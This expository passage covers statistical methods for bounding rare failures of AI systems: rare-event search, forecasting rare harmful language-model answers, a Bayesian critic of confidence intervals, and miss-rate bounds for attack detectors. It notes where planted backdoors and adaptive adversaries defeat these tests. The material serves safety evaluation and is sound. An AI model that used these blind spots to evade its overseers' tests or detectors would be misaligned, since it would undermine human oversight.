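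This method, called multi-level splitting, was tested on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Other researchers had already proved that the network could violate exactly 172 of 500 stated properties. Ten billion random samples turned up no violation of eight of these. Multi-level splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for random sampling.

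The assumption here is that scores rise gradually on the way to a failure, so a search can reach it in small steps. A planted backdoor can cause a failure without that gradual rise.

Both methods measure how often failures would occur by chance. Webb and colleagues say theirs may be unsuitable when there is "an explicit and effective adversary". The method treats any failure probability below a preset cutoff as zero, but an adversary needs only one input that causes a failure, however improbable under random sampling.

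### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A company may test a language model on 1,000 queries and then release it to users who send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use the small test to predict how dangerous the worst query in the larger set will be.

A language model's answers are partly random, so the same query may get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one another time. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each test query, even when p is tiny. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest-scoring queries. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten points and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

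Suppose the cutoff for the most dangerous 1% of 1,000 test queries is a 10⁻⁸ probability of a harmful answer, and the cutoff for the most dangerous 0.1% is 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves as the queries become ten times rarer. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. A developer who saw no harmful answer in the test should therefore expect 100,000 queries to include one that produces a harmful answer in about one of every ten attempts.

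Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, this fell to 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the forecasts outside a factor of ten were wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

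The risk can also be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

The forecast assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and that the ten worst cases already lie on the straight part of the curve. Jones and colleagues did not study adversaries who change their queries in response to the model, and their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test set. They compare their method with searching directly for the worst query, which can find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use and miss common ones by searching among the wrong queries.

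### Simulating the case at hand

A confidence bound can also fail a stress test. Many 95% confidence intervals rely on approximations that may be poor for a particular dataset. A statistician can check such an interval by simulating data from a known distribution and counting how often the interval contains the true value, but the result depends on the distribution chosen.

*A Bayesian Critic for Frequentist Procedures*, a May 2026 working paper by Andrews, Essig Aberg and Shapiro, uses the data to choose the distributions on which to test a method. Its hypothetical critic starts with a prior over possible distributions and updates it on the sample. In the default version, a computer gives every observation a random weight and treats the weighted sample as one possible population. It draws several hundred new samples from that population, applies the statistical method to each, and records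 how often the interval contains the population's true value. It does this for 200 sets of weights. The critic's doubt is the share of these populations in which the method falls short of its guarantee by more than a chosen margin.

Andrews and colleagues applied this to 36 published studies based on randomised trials. They considered intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, and measured the doubt that these contain it even 90% of the time. The doubt averaged 0.14 across all the studies. It averaged 0.04 in the one-third of studies where single observations had the least influence, and 0.29 in the one-third where they had the most.

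Andrews and colleagues also checked several ways of estimating how much schooling raises earnings. One method's guarantee holds only if many separate sources of evidence agree exactly. The critic was almost certain that this method's interval fell short of its guarantee, because the sources almost never agree exactly in the simulated populations. The critic's doubt was only 0.07 for a newer method that does not require exact agreement. Andrews and colleagues think exact agreement is implausible in reality too, but a critic whose prior assumed it could reach a different conclusion.

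Such a check can narrow the doubt about a guarantee, but it cannot restore the guarantee. If the critic doubts the guarantee, at least one reasonable person cannot rely on it, and even if the critic is satisfied, another reasonable person with a different prior may still have doubts. Andrews and colleagues point out that if everyone accepted the critic's prior, they could use the critic's conclusions about the quantity of interest directly and would not need the guarantee.

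The default critic is least useful when a detector has a perfect test result. If the detector catches all 299 attacks, reweighting the results always gives a miss rate of zero, so the critic never detects a failure in any upper bound. The critic helps more when the test contains a few misses. With a true miss rate of 0.3% and 1,000 trials, the standard 95% interval (the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contains the true rate only about 80% of the time. Given three misses in 1,000 trials, the critic would simulate miss rates near 0.3% and reveal this low coverage.

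The method also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, which rules out an adaptive adversary.

### Combining a theorem, a test and a search

In the example of the two detectors, a search for attacks might have found attack C, which neither the theorem nor tests on attacks A and B could have revealed. Searching among attacks that a theorem already covers cannot strengthen a correct proof, although it can expose a bug in the program. Testers should therefore spend most of their effort on attacks the theorem does not cover.

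Webb and colleagues compared their search with a certificate on 50 images of digits. The certificate gives a lower limit on the share of images for which no small change alters the answer, and the search gives an upper limit.

A detector's developer could do the same with 1,000 forged photographs drawn at random from those the detector will face. Suppose the detector flags 900 of them and a certificate guarantees that no change within some radius would alter its answer. For another 60, a search finds a change within the radius that gets the forgery through. The other 40 have no certificate, but the search finds no such change for them either. An adversary who can make any change within the radius could therefore get between 6% and 10% of these forgeries past the detector.

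A confidence bound extends this range to forgeries outside the sample. The worst-case miss rate within the radius is at least 4.8% and at most 11.7%, each with 95% confidence by the exact method. Both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence, because the chance that either is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the two 5% allowances, whether or not the two errors are independent. Each photograph enters the calculation once. A failed search on one of the 900 certified photographs would not lower the upper limit, because the certificate has already ruled out a successful change.

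After training the detector on the 60 successful forgeries, the developer needs a fresh sample to calculate a new bound. Rerunning the old test for this purpose would count the same evidence twice. If the detector now catches all 60, this shows that the repair worked on those forgeries, but they are no longer a random sample. When Uesato and colleagues retested their systems on the situations that had caused failures in training, they found no failures for one version of the simulated body, although the system still failed in other situations.

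The same applies to choosing a method. A developer who tries several detectors or several kinds of interval on one dataset and reports the one that looks best has used the same data to choose the method and to judge it. Andrews and colleagues recommend running the critic on data held back for the purpose.

A regulator who relies on expert opinion can also count the same test twice. Suppose an expert trusts a detector partly because of a clean test. If the regulator starts from the expert's opinion and then updates on that test again, a result that should divide the odds of a dangerous flaw by only 13.7 will seem to divide them by 188.

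Separate tests can also share a weakness. Suppose the same person judges a random test and a search, and there is a 5% chance that this person cannot recognise the relevant kind of failure. If they can recognise it, each test exposes an unsafe system 90% of the time, independently of the other. A safe system always passes both. An unsafe system then passes each test with probability 14.5%, so one clean result divides the odds that the system is unsafe by 6.9. Two clean results divide the odds by 17, rather than the 48 obtained by multiplying the two factors, because a judge who overlooks the failure in one test will overlook it in the other. However many further tests this person judges, clean results can never divide the odds by more than 20. If two people with independent blind spots each judged one test, two clean results would divide the odds by 48.
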